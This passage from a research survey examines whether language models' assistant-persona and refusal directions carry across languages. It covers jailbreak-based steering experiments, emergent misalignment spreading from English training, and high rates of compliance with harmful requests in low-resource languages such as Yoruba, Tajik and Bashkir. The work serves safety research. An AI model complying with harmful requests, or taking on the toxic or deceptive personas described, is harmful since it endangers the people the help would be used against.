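The filter should remove most of this dilution, yet the axes in low-resource languages were still short. But the filter depends on ratings from GPT-4.1-mini, and nobody checked these against human ratings in each language. An answer in Swahili could also pass as fully role-playing while showing little of the character. For example, an alien who never mentions being an AI but otherwise gives standard advice would be closer to the default state than an alien with a vivid personality.

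The model took on roles less than half as often in these languages, which also fits poorly with the idea that it is easier to move out of the assistant persona in them. If its default state were already close to role-playing, it should have taken on roles more often. Perhaps the model understood the translated instructions less well, or had learned too little Swahili to write convincingly as a prisoner or an angel. In either case, the short distance between the two states would reflect a weaker ability to play characters rather than a weaker assistant persona.

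### Would any direction look weaker?

All of these controls test whether some other property of a language explains its axis. They don't address the broader possibility that every direction gets shorter and less like its English counterpart when a model knows a language poorly. The pattern would then be real but have little to do with the assistant.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, found this kind of pattern for two subjects unrelated to personas. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of five small Qwen and Gemma models in 16 languages. Some classifiers separated true from false statements about the locations of cities, and others separated positive from negative hotel reviews. The weights of each classifier form a direction, which the researchers compared across languages. For the hotel reviews in a Qwen model with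 1.8 billion parameters, the German and French directions had similarities above 0.6 with the English direction in most layers. For Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, the similarity was usually below 0.3.

The drop is at least as large as the one for the assistant, but part of it arises because the classifiers often failed in the low-resource languages. On the statements about cities, the largest Qwen model's classifier was right 99% of the time in English and 39% of the time in Tamil, when guessing would give about 50%. A classifier that has learned nothing useful has an almost arbitrary direction, so it is unlikely to match the English one. The Swahili persona axis is much more reliable, given the agreement of 0.886 between runs. The probing study also relied on machine translation.

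Said and Shock (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*. They used the same kind of subtraction as Yoo and colleagues on a model of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B. Their direction separates sentences about African cities, foods, languages and landmarks from sentences about Western ones. At layer 19 of 60, the angle between a language's direction and the English one was 26 degrees for Danish (a cosine of about 0.90), 42 for Finnish (0.74), 75 for Swahili (0.26) and 84 for Zulu (0.10). The Swahili and English directions were therefore even less alike than the Swahili and English persona axes.

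That result shows that a direction for ordinary content can vary between languages as much as the persona direction does. It doesn't show that lack of text is the reason, since Wolof has much less text online than Swahili but its angle was only 50 degrees. Said and Shock don't attribute the order of the languages to training data, because their design can't separate its effect from those of tokenisation and translation quality. The sentences were also about Africa, which could have different associations in Swahili and Danish.

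Research on refusal has similarly mixed results. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found roughly parallel refusal directions across 14 languages, nearly all of them well resourced. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found large differences for most of the low-resource languages they tested.

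There is also evidence that a direction can stay similar to its English counterpart in a language with little text. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment directions by subtracting the average activation for negative words from the average for positive ones. The direction for Javanese, one of the low-resource languages in the persona study, had a cosine of 0.912 with the English one in Qwen3 4B and 0.968 in Llama 3.2 3B.

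These cosines may be too high. The researchers gave the models isolated words and short phrases, and averaged the cosines over all layers. In Llama, the direction was complete by the first layer and hardly changed in length until the last few, which is odd for a direction that depends on a word's meaning. Language models often produce extremely large activations on the first token of a text. If positive and negative words differ in their average number of tokens, subtracting their activations could leave some of that first-token activation in the direction, and it would point the same way in every language.

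The sentiment study's results on length match the persona study's. Of the languages Laurent and colleagues compared, Javanese had the shortest direction in all three models. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, provide a general reason. They measured how similar the activations for randomly chosen tokens are to one another, in 30 languages and nine models. In most layers, the activations were more similar in languages with less text. Halfway through Qwen3 8B, for example, the correlation between this similarity and the amount of text was −0.89. When all of a language's activations point in similar directions, the difference between any two averages tends to be small.

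The short axes in low-resource languages are therefore probably not specific to the assistant, since the evidence for a general effect on length is strong. The evidence on direction is mixed. The differences in direction could be specific to the assistant, because sentiment seems to stay aligned in at least one low-resource language, but none of these studies uses the same model, languages and method as the persona study.

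Yoo and colleagues could have settled much of this by measuring a direction unrelated to personas across languages, but they did not. Their only control unrelated to personas was a random direction in the steering experiment, where each language's own axis affected harmful answers slightly more than the English axis did. A random direction can't show how much a meaningful one normally changes between English and Swahili.

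Researchers could build a better control from the existing answers. Some of the 50 questions are about personal life, such as friendship and loneliness, and others are about public matters, such as economic growth and pandemics. In each language, researchers could subtract the average default activation for the public questions from the average for the personal ones. This would give a topic direction from the same model, layer and translator, without role-playing or a judge. A second run in each language would show how noisy this direction is.

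If the topic direction also fell from about 0.9 in Spanish to about 0.4 in Swahili, the persona results would mostly reflect how the model represents Swahili in general. If it stayed near 0.9 in both, the persona direction would be shared across languages much less than the topic direction. This would be much stronger evidence for a separate persona in low-resource languages.

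## Whether steering and training a persona in one language changes it in others

Cosine similarity alone can't show how much differences between persona directions affect behavior, so researchers also steer or train a model in one language and measure the effect in another.

The similarity between directions doesn't always predict their effects on a model. In *PRISM* (2026), researchers estimated directions that induce or suppress a behavior in tool-calling models, using one of five languages for each, and tested them in the other four. Ministral's directions were the most alike across languages, with a mean cosine of 0.90, but steering changed its behavior by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, partly because the model could be steered only weakly. Qwen's behavior changed by 64 points. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* found that two versions of a 14-billion-parameter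 Qwen model, both trained to misbehave, had learned directions with a cosine of just 0.04, yet the directions had similar effects later in the network. English and Swahili persona directions could likewise differ at one layer and have much the same effect at later ones.

Transfer experiments can also mislead. Strong steering can make up for a partly wrong direction. Another problem, which Ivanova found in some low-resource languages, is that a model may already comply with nearly every harmful request, so almost any intervention will seem to have removed its refusals.

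### Steering the assistant in nine languages

Yoo and colleagues tested whether a language's own Assistant Axis steers Qwen3-32B better than the English one. They used 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They put the AIM jailbreak before each request and translated it too, because the model often answered in English when the jailbreak was in English.

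The experiment added one of three vectors at layer 32: the language's own axis, the English axis or a random direction. Each vector was scaled to the typical size of activations in the language being tested, so a given strength produced the same relative change in every language. A second language model rated the answers. The harmful assistance rate was the share of answers rated as giving clear, useful help with the request.

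The rate was 51.1% without steering. Steering towards the assistant pole at strength 0.75 lowered it to 22.9%, and steering away from the pole at strength 0.50 raised it to 57.7%. When steering away, the rate averaged across strengths was 2.1 percentage points higher with the language's own axis than with the English one.

A gap of only 2.1 points is consistent with large differences between the axes, because steering away from the assistant had little effect to begin with. It raised the rate by only 6.6 points, probably because the jailbreak already accounted for most of the rate. The cosines between the English axis and these languages' own axes average roughly 0.7. If only the shared part matters and the effect is proportional to strength, the English axis should have about 70% of the effect of a language's own axis. The gap would then be about 30% of 6.6 points, or 2 points. This estimate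 is rough, since the 2.1 points is an average over several strengths.

The results for steering towards the assistant fit this calculation less well. The rate fell by 28 points, so the English axis should have been about 8 points less effective than the language's own axis. It was only 1.8 points less effective at a strength of 0.25, and the two axes had similar effects when the steering was strong. One possible explanation is that strong steering along either axis prevents most of the harmful answers that steering can prevent, so using the better axis makes little difference. Another is that the part of the English axis perpendicular to the other language's axis also makes the model safer.

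Engineers could therefore probably use the English axis to make a model safer in many languages, provided the steering is strong and scaled to each language. But the averages could hide a large difference in Swahili, whose axis is the least like the English one. They also include Chinese, in which the jailbreak produced no fully harmful answers even without steering, so steering towards the assistant could not reduce their number.

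### How well other directions transfer

Judging whether the persona transfers unusually well or badly requires comparing it with other directions. Figurative language is a demanding comparison because idioms and metaphors are often specific to one language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages and four models, including Qwen3-32B, the model in the persona study.

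To get a direction for each language and figure of speech, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation for literal image captions from its average for figurative examples. They added this direction to the model's activations while it read a prompt that asked it to continue a new literal caption and didn't mention style. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, adding a direction from another language raised the share of continuations that contained it from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor and 1.0 for sarcasm.

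Liu and colleagues also split each language's direction into a shared part and a part of its own. Let v be the language's direction and m the average of the other languages' directions, scaled to length one. The remainder is

r = v − (v · m) m

which is the part of v at right angles to the average. They scaled r to length one as well, and steered with v, m and r at the same strength. These are the rates of figurative language in Qwen3-32B, in percent:

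| Language of the output | No steering | Own direction | Other languages' directions, one at a time | Average of other languages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.6 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 31.5 | 12.4 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Bengali | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Spanish | 5.9 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| Italian | 8.3 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 18.1 |
| German | 8.9 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 12.9 |

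On average, a language's own direction raised the rate by 13.8 points, and a direction from another language raised it by 11.7, about 85% as much. In English, Spanish and German, the average of the other languages' directions worked better than the language's own direction, and the remainder did little or nothing. In Chinese and Italian, the remainder kept at least half of the effect, so the model also uses something specific to those languages. However, scaling the remainder up to full length probably exaggerates its importance.

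The languages may share something broader than a figure of speech. The figurative examples and the captions come from different kinds of text, so the directions could partly represent lively writing as opposed to plain description. Liu and colleagues found that directions for the other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one. The Assistant Axis may likewise represent something broader than the assistant persona.

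Logical reasoning should depend less on language. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, were valid. Models tend to call a syllogism valid when its conclusion is merely plausible. The researchers trained a classifier on model activations to detect valid arguments. For each new syllogism, they moved the model's activations towards the average for the predicted class. They built the classifier and the averages from English and tested the method in nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

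The average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B in those languages rose from 65% to 83%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 77%. The English classifier decides which answer to steer towards, so these gains don't show that the models reasoned better. When it chose correctly, the steered models gave the correct answer at least 97% of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from the classifier choosing the wrong answer, and its accuracy in Qwen fell from 97% in English to 87% in the other languages. The experiment is good evidence that the models represent "valid" and "invalid" similarly across languages, and that steering along this difference works in all of them.

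Maraia and colleagues also trained small neural networks to turn the activations for an English syllogism into those for its abstract form, such as "all X are Y". In Mistral 7B, one of these networks led to the right answer 92% of the time in English when the classifier was correct, but only 48% in other languages. With a simpler linear version, the rate fell only from 82% to 76%. The more flexible method had probably learned details specific to English. This is a reason to expect a single persona direction to transfer better than a more complex correction tuned on English conversations.

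Compared with these other directions, persona directions don't transfer unusually well or unusually poorly between languages. By the rough calculation above, the English axis had about two thirds of the effect of a language's own axis when steering away from the assistant. In *PRISM*, steering kept its whole effect in another language with Qwen. With Llama, it kept 57% of its effect when inducing the behavior and 45% when suppressing it. These percentages depend heavily on the model, the steering strength and how much the behavior can change, so we can't use them to rank how well persona directions transfer against those for figurative language or reasoning.

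Within a model, transfer seems to be better between more similar languages. Portuguese and Spanish had the most similar directions in *PRISM* and the strongest transfer. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, likewise found that vectors for improving a model's performance in one language worked better in languages with similar representations. If the same is true of personas, the English axis should work worst in languages like Swahili.

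### Why transfer can be easier in one direction

Kim and Kang (2026) found that evil vectors don't transfer equally well both ways between languages, in a workshop paper titled *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Evil Vectors Is Directionally Asymmetric*. An evil vector is a persona vector, meaning a direction for a character trait. *Persona vectors* introduced these vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and used them to track and control changes in a model's personality. According to Yoo and colleagues, Kim and Kang found that evil vectors transfer more effectively from high-resource languages to low-resource ones. If two languages simply shared a persona direction, steering should transfer equally well both ways.

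This asymmetry may have several causes. A vector from a high-resource language is probably a better estimate of the trait, because the model expresses the trait more consistently in a language it handles well. Such vectors may also be longer, as the assistant's persona vectors were. If evil vectors differ in length by the same factor and researchers add them without rescaling, a vector from a high-resource language shifts the model's activations about twice as far. The asymmetry would then be partly due to vector length, which researchers could check by giving all the vectors the same length.

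The effect of steering could also depend on the language. In a low-resource language, the model's default state may be closer to the state that produces harmful answers, so the same amount of steering may move it a larger fraction of the way there. The model may also have less safety training to overcome in that language.

Low-resource languages may depend on mechanisms that the model learned mainly from high-resource ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traced the connections across layers that lead models to refuse harmful requests. Several languages share a small set of these connections, and the paper concludes that this set transfers safety from high-resource languages to the others. A steering vector derived from English would probably act on such shared connections, while one derived from Swahili might also contain features that matter only in Swahili.

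In the figurative language study, the effect of steering depended heavily on the language being steered. Bengali was the best source language in Qwen3-8B, although it does not have a lot of text. Its directions raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but directions from other languages had no benefit in Bengali (−0.6 points). German directions raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points, while directions from other languages raised it in German by 19.4.

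Part of this contrast arises because the two sources are averaged over different target languages. Bengali's average as a source includes German, which is easy to steer, while German's includes Bengali, which is hard to steer. Swapping this one target out of five accounts for about 4 of the 12 points between the two sources. The rest suggests that a model can represent a property clearly in Bengali and still have trouble expressing it there. Even when explicitly asked for figurative language in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced the intended kind only 21% of the time, compared with 61% for Ministral.

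*Donors and Recipients* (2025) similarly found that how much a target language gained from training in another language depended mainly on the target language itself. Studies of evil vectors therefore need to compare vectors from different source languages in the same target language. Otherwise, a weak effect in Swahili could mean either that the English vector is wrong for Swahili or that the model can't play an evil character convincingly in Swahili.

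### When harmful training spreads

Steering affects a model only while researchers add the direction, whereas training changes the model permanently. The clearest test of whether training a persona in one language changes it in others comes from emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers first saw this when they trained GPT-4o only on insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

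*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether the effect crosses languages. The researchers trained Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text, then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misbehavior spread to all of them, but unevenly. The models seemed to have a common misalignment direction, and the effect was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with it.

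The result is important because it did not require translating the harmful text. However, researchers disagree about what emergent misalignment is, so it is unclear whether the change spread through the assistant persona.

One account is that the training changes which character the model plays. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026) used SAEs to compare models before and after such training, and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that in four open models the training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and made misaligned models behave almost normally. If those features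 are active in every language, changing them through English training would change the character in every language.

The other account explains the effect without a persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the average of the training examples. The trained model tended to give more evil answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and training data. They found no general misalignment direction that worked across differently trained models, and concluded that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

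This second account could also explain the uneven spread in Tiny Aya. A Portuguese question probably produces activations closer to those of the English training text than a Yoruba question does, so it should be affected more even if the model has no shared assistant. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could test whether a language's distance from the English training examples or its overlap with the misalignment direction better predicts the spread. They could also check whether the English training weakened the same assistant features on Yoruba prompts.

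Low-resource languages pose a further problem, because it can be hard to tell misalignment from a general loss of ability, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out. A small model may write poor Hausa after any additional training in English. Depending on the judge, a confused answer could count as harmful or harmless, making the spread of misalignment look larger or smaller than it is. Training a second copy on harmless English text of the same kind would show how much of the change is due to the harmful content.

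### Whether good character training carries over

If languages share a persona, improvements made in one language should also carry over to others. For example, training the assistant to be more honest in English could make it somewhat more honest in Hausa. But a mistake in the English training data would spread too, and a developer who tested only in English could miss harm that began with training in another language.

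There is much less evidence about deliberate character training than about harmful training. The closest evidence comes from *Personality Vector* (2025), which trained models on English dialogue to have particular personality traits, then added the resulting change in the weights to separate models adapted for Korean and Chinese. Those models' personalities changed in the intended direction. But both languages have a lot of text online, and traits such as extraversion are only a small part of an assistant's character, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would keep its honesty or its values when a user wrote in Swahili.

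Safety training offers a less direct comparison. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small BlueDot Impact project, compared training on English examples with training on translated ones. On one set of harmful requests, the average rate of safe answers over five languages was 57.0% before training. Training on English examples raised it to 75.4%, translating the prompts raised it to 83.2%, and translating the written reasoning as well raised it to 84.2%. English training therefore achieved about two thirds of the largest improvement. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better even on English requests, so adding other languages didn't have to worsen its results in English.

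A model's answers can become safer without any change in its character, because it may only have learned to recognize more harmful requests. A direct test would train two copies of a model on examples of a desired character, one in English only and the other in several languages, then measure each copy's behavior and Assistant Axis in languages absent from both training sets. The test should also include repairing misaligned models. Wang found that a few hundred good examples can restore a model with emergent misalignment, but if the repair spreads across languages as unevenly as the damage did in Tiny Aya, a model could seem restored in English and still misbehave in another language.

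## Refusal across languages

If the assistant persona is weaker in some languages, that could affect how often models refuse harmful requests. Researchers have measured how models respond to such requests in more than 30 languages. They agree that models refuse less often in languages with little text online, but they disagree about why.

### How often models refuse

In 2023, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. They found that models complied substantially more often when a request was in a lower-resource language. Researchers still use the set. Yoo and colleagues, for example, took the requests for their jailbreak experiment from it. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that MultiJail's requests are translations and so lack local context.

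Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages and gave them to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured each model's compliance rate, the share of requests it did not refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 1.9% in English and under 12% in ten of the other languages, but 25% in Japanese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B's rate was under 8% in every language except Yoruba, where it was 57%.

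Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended this dataset to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers also tested harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything in a language isn't recognising harm. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused in the six low-resource languages, with the share of harmless requests in brackets:

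| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 67.0% (5.8%) | 40.9% (4.8%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

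Refusal rates differ as much between models as between languages. Gemma refuses nearly as many harmful requests in Swahili as it does in high-resource languages (94.5%), while Qwen refuses fewer than a quarter. Weak refusals are therefore not inevitable in languages with little text online.

These models are small and fairly old. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. But each language had only 14 requests, so one answer changes a rate by about 7 percentage points. The English requests were also direct, while those in the other languages had a cultural or fictional framing. Faruna reports that such framing made the model more likely to comply in English too, so it probably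 explains part of the gap.

Azime and colleagues provide more recent figures for ten African languages. They wrote scenarios for particular countries with the help of a language model, and native speakers checked the scenarios and translations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it handled safety and for the quality of its language. Some of the results were:

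| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety scores also cover harmless requests, which a model should answer, so they are not refusal rates. They still suggest that the gap between languages is much smaller in the strongest commercial models. The 2-point gap for GPT-5.6 Luna may be slightly understated, because the judge is a model from the same family.

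### When garbled text counts as a refusal

The models with the lowest safety scores in African languages also tended to write those languages badly. Azime and colleagues found many answers that failed to help with a harmful request only because they were incomplete, incoherent or unrelated to it. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can make a model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Wolof. It clearly refuses 40, gives usable help with 30, and answers the other 30 with broken or repetitive text. A researcher who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 70%. One who counts only clear refusals would report a refusal rate of 40% and a compliance rate of 60%, although only 30 of the answers could help someone do harm.

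This may have affected the Yoruba results from Aziz and colleagues. Qwen "refused" 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so recognising harm can't explain most of these refusals. Some may be garbled answers that the judge mistook for refusals, and in others the model may have said that it didn't understand the request.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how the responses are judged. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, while Wang and colleagues translated the responses into English and rated them with WildGuard, a model built to detect harmful content and refusals. Both tested the same three models in Yoruba on 572 harmful requests from the same dataset. Gemma's refusal rate was 67% with GPT-4o-mini and 43% with WildGuard. For Qwen the rates were 44% and 26%, and for Llama 21% and 17%. Aziz and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched human ratings on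 92.5% of 600 responses, but it mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse.

Faruna's method could undercount or overcount refusals. It searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would miss a refusal written in Hausa. It also treated answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, so it could count an answer that broke off early as a refusal.

Even so, the gap remains. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers read models' answers in four African languages. They found a lot of repetition in Twi and corrupted script in Amharic, but also a fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request. A model that is harmless only because it writes poorly could become more dangerous as its writing improves, unless its refusals improve too. Azime and colleagues found that training two small models on examples of good answers replaced many garbled answers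 with proper refusals.

### Similar refusal directions in 14 languages

A refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work in English had found that it strongly influences whether a model refuses. Wang and colleagues calculated it for each of their 14 languages, using activations at the chat template's tokens between the request and the reply, which are the same in every language.

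The directions were approximately parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between languages was highest around layer 12, where the model's refusal direction had the most effect. Steering confirmed that the directions were largely interchangeable. Adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception, as adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

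If the directions are so similar, it is puzzling that models refuse less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the request's average distance from other requests of its own kind, harmful or harmless, and b is its average distance from requests of the other kind. A harmful request that averages a distance of 4 from other harmful requests and 5 from harmless ones scores 0.2. If its average distance from the harmless ones were 8, it would score 0.5. The overall score is the average over all requests.

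English had the highest score in all three models, but the scores for the other languages don't match how often the models complied. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

Yoruba has the second-highest silhouette score but by far the most compliance with harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B has the same mismatch, and Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if the group is close to the harmless requests. The silhouette score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba.

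A comparison within each language supports their explanation better. A model's representations of the harmful requests it answered lay between those of the harmful requests it refused and those of harmless requests. But Wang and colleagues took these measurements at a point where the model is already preparing to refuse or comply, so a harmful request it is about to answer would look less like the ones it refuses even if the model had recognised the harm earlier. They acknowledge that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, and that their analysis concerns refusal, the later step.

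### Languages where the directions differ

Of the 14 languages in that study, only Yoruba clearly has few resources. Ivanova repeated the study on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik:

| Language | Compliance rate | After adding the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
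| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

In this model, languages with lower separation scores had higher compliance, except that Bashkir and Tajik were reversed. But Yoruba's separation score was 0.085 in this model and 0.288 in the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Such a large difference between related models is another reason not to rely on this score.

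Ivanova interprets the results for Bashkir and Tajik as a limit on how well the English direction transfers. In each language, the direction still made the model refuse more than half of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered. Applying it at a higher strength might have produced more refusals, because Aziz and colleagues found that refusals in low-resource languages peak at higher strengths.

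Translation errors may explain some of the high compliance. Ivanova machine-translated the requests and checked the results using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir translations. If a translation lost what made a request harmful, answering it wouldn't be a safety failure.

The study also measured how much existing refusals depend on each direction, by testing how far compliance rises when the direction no longer has any influence. This comparison has a ceiling effect. In Tajik, the model already complies with 92% of requests, so compliance can rise by at most 8 points, compared with about 75 points in Belarusian. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the room available:

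Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

For the English direction, compliance in Tajik rose from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is only 7 points, but it is 89% of the possible increase, so the model's few refusals in Tajik depend heavily on the English direction. In Bashkir, compliance rose by 81% of the possible increase. When the model refuses in these languages, it seems to use much the same mechanism as in English.

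The directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik requests were much less effective, even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals do not reliably affect refusals in any language. The paper's figures are less clear-cut, because the Tajik direction produced 63% of the possible change in refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The corrected figures for Bashkir and Tajik as target languages are also unstable, since only a few dozen answers could change.

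The similarity between directions also depends on the layer where researchers measure it. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. It was most similar to the English direction between layers 35 and 40, while the Tajik direction was most similar between layers 20 and 25. A comparison at one layer can therefore miss a direction that the model represents earlier or later in another language.

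Oppong and colleagues found even less in common between English and four African languages: Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction harmful requests in each language reproduce:

retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The share of the English signal that a request in another language produces equals the cosine similarity between the two languages' directions multiplied by the length of that language's direction relative to the English one. At layer 16, this share was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. There, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili direction was about 59% as long as the English one, so both the different angle and the shorter length reduced the share.

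The researchers also tested whether unfamiliar cultural references caused the mismatch with English. Native speakers corrected literal translations of each request, then rewrote them to fit local ways of speaking. The directions from the two versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, so most of the mismatch was already present in the literal translations.

Oppong and colleagues, like Ivanova, used translated requests, but native speakers had corrected theirs. The study's main weakness is that they did not steer the models, so they can't show that the missing signal causes the missing refusals. They also warn that the tokenizer breaks up African words, especially in Amharic, which could distort the activations before the model evaluates safety.

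### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Wang and colleagues describe refusal directions as universal, while Oppong and colleagues see little evidence of a shared representation of harm. The choice of languages explains much of the disagreement. Models refuse reliably in nearly all the languages Wang and colleagues studied, and Yoruba was an exception in that study too.

The studies also selected their requests differently. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests if the model was unlikely to begin its answer with a refusal, so their Yoruba direction comes from the minority of requests that the model treats most like English ones. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so their directions probably draw on many requests that the model would have answered. An average over those requests would contain less of whatever produces a refusal. Wang and colleagues also searched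 for the layer and token where the direction had the most effect, while Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from the last input token at a single layer.

Perhaps the most important difference is between steering a model and observing it. Adding the English direction puts the model in a state that leads to refusal, and the later layers may turn that state into a refusal in any language. Oppong and colleagues instead measured whether a harmful request in Hausa puts the model in that state by itself, which it can fail to do even if steering works perfectly.

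According to Yoo and colleagues, *BabelSteering* (Stein and colleagues, 2026) showed that steering with refusal directions from English can make models refuse more harmful requests in other languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method used no examples in those languages and reduced scores on a test of general knowledge by less than 0.35 percentage points. However, it could have little effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, depending on how a model behaved before steering. The paper concludes that models have a refusal mechanism that requests in low-resource languages fail to activate.

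A rise in refusals is weak evidence that steering has repaired this mechanism, because strong steering can make a model refuse everything. When Aziz and colleagues adapted the AdaSteer method to low-resource languages, the adapted method made models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests. The useful measure is the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

### Unrecognised harm, a weak refusal or a weak assistant

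There are at least three possible reasons why a model refuses less often in a low-resource language. It may not recognise that the request is harmful. It may recognise the harm, but the connection from harm to refusal may be weak in that language. Or the assistant persona itself may be weak, so that the model is less inclined to behave as an assistant that turns down harmful requests. These accounts make different predictions:

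| Account | Harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations | What should restore refusals | Other assistant behavior in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is not recognised | Hard to tell apart | Strengthening the signal for harm | Mostly normal |
| The refusal response is weak | Easy to tell apart | Strengthening the response itself | Mostly normal |
| The assistant persona is weak | Easy to tell apart | Moving the model towards the assistant pole | Also weaker |

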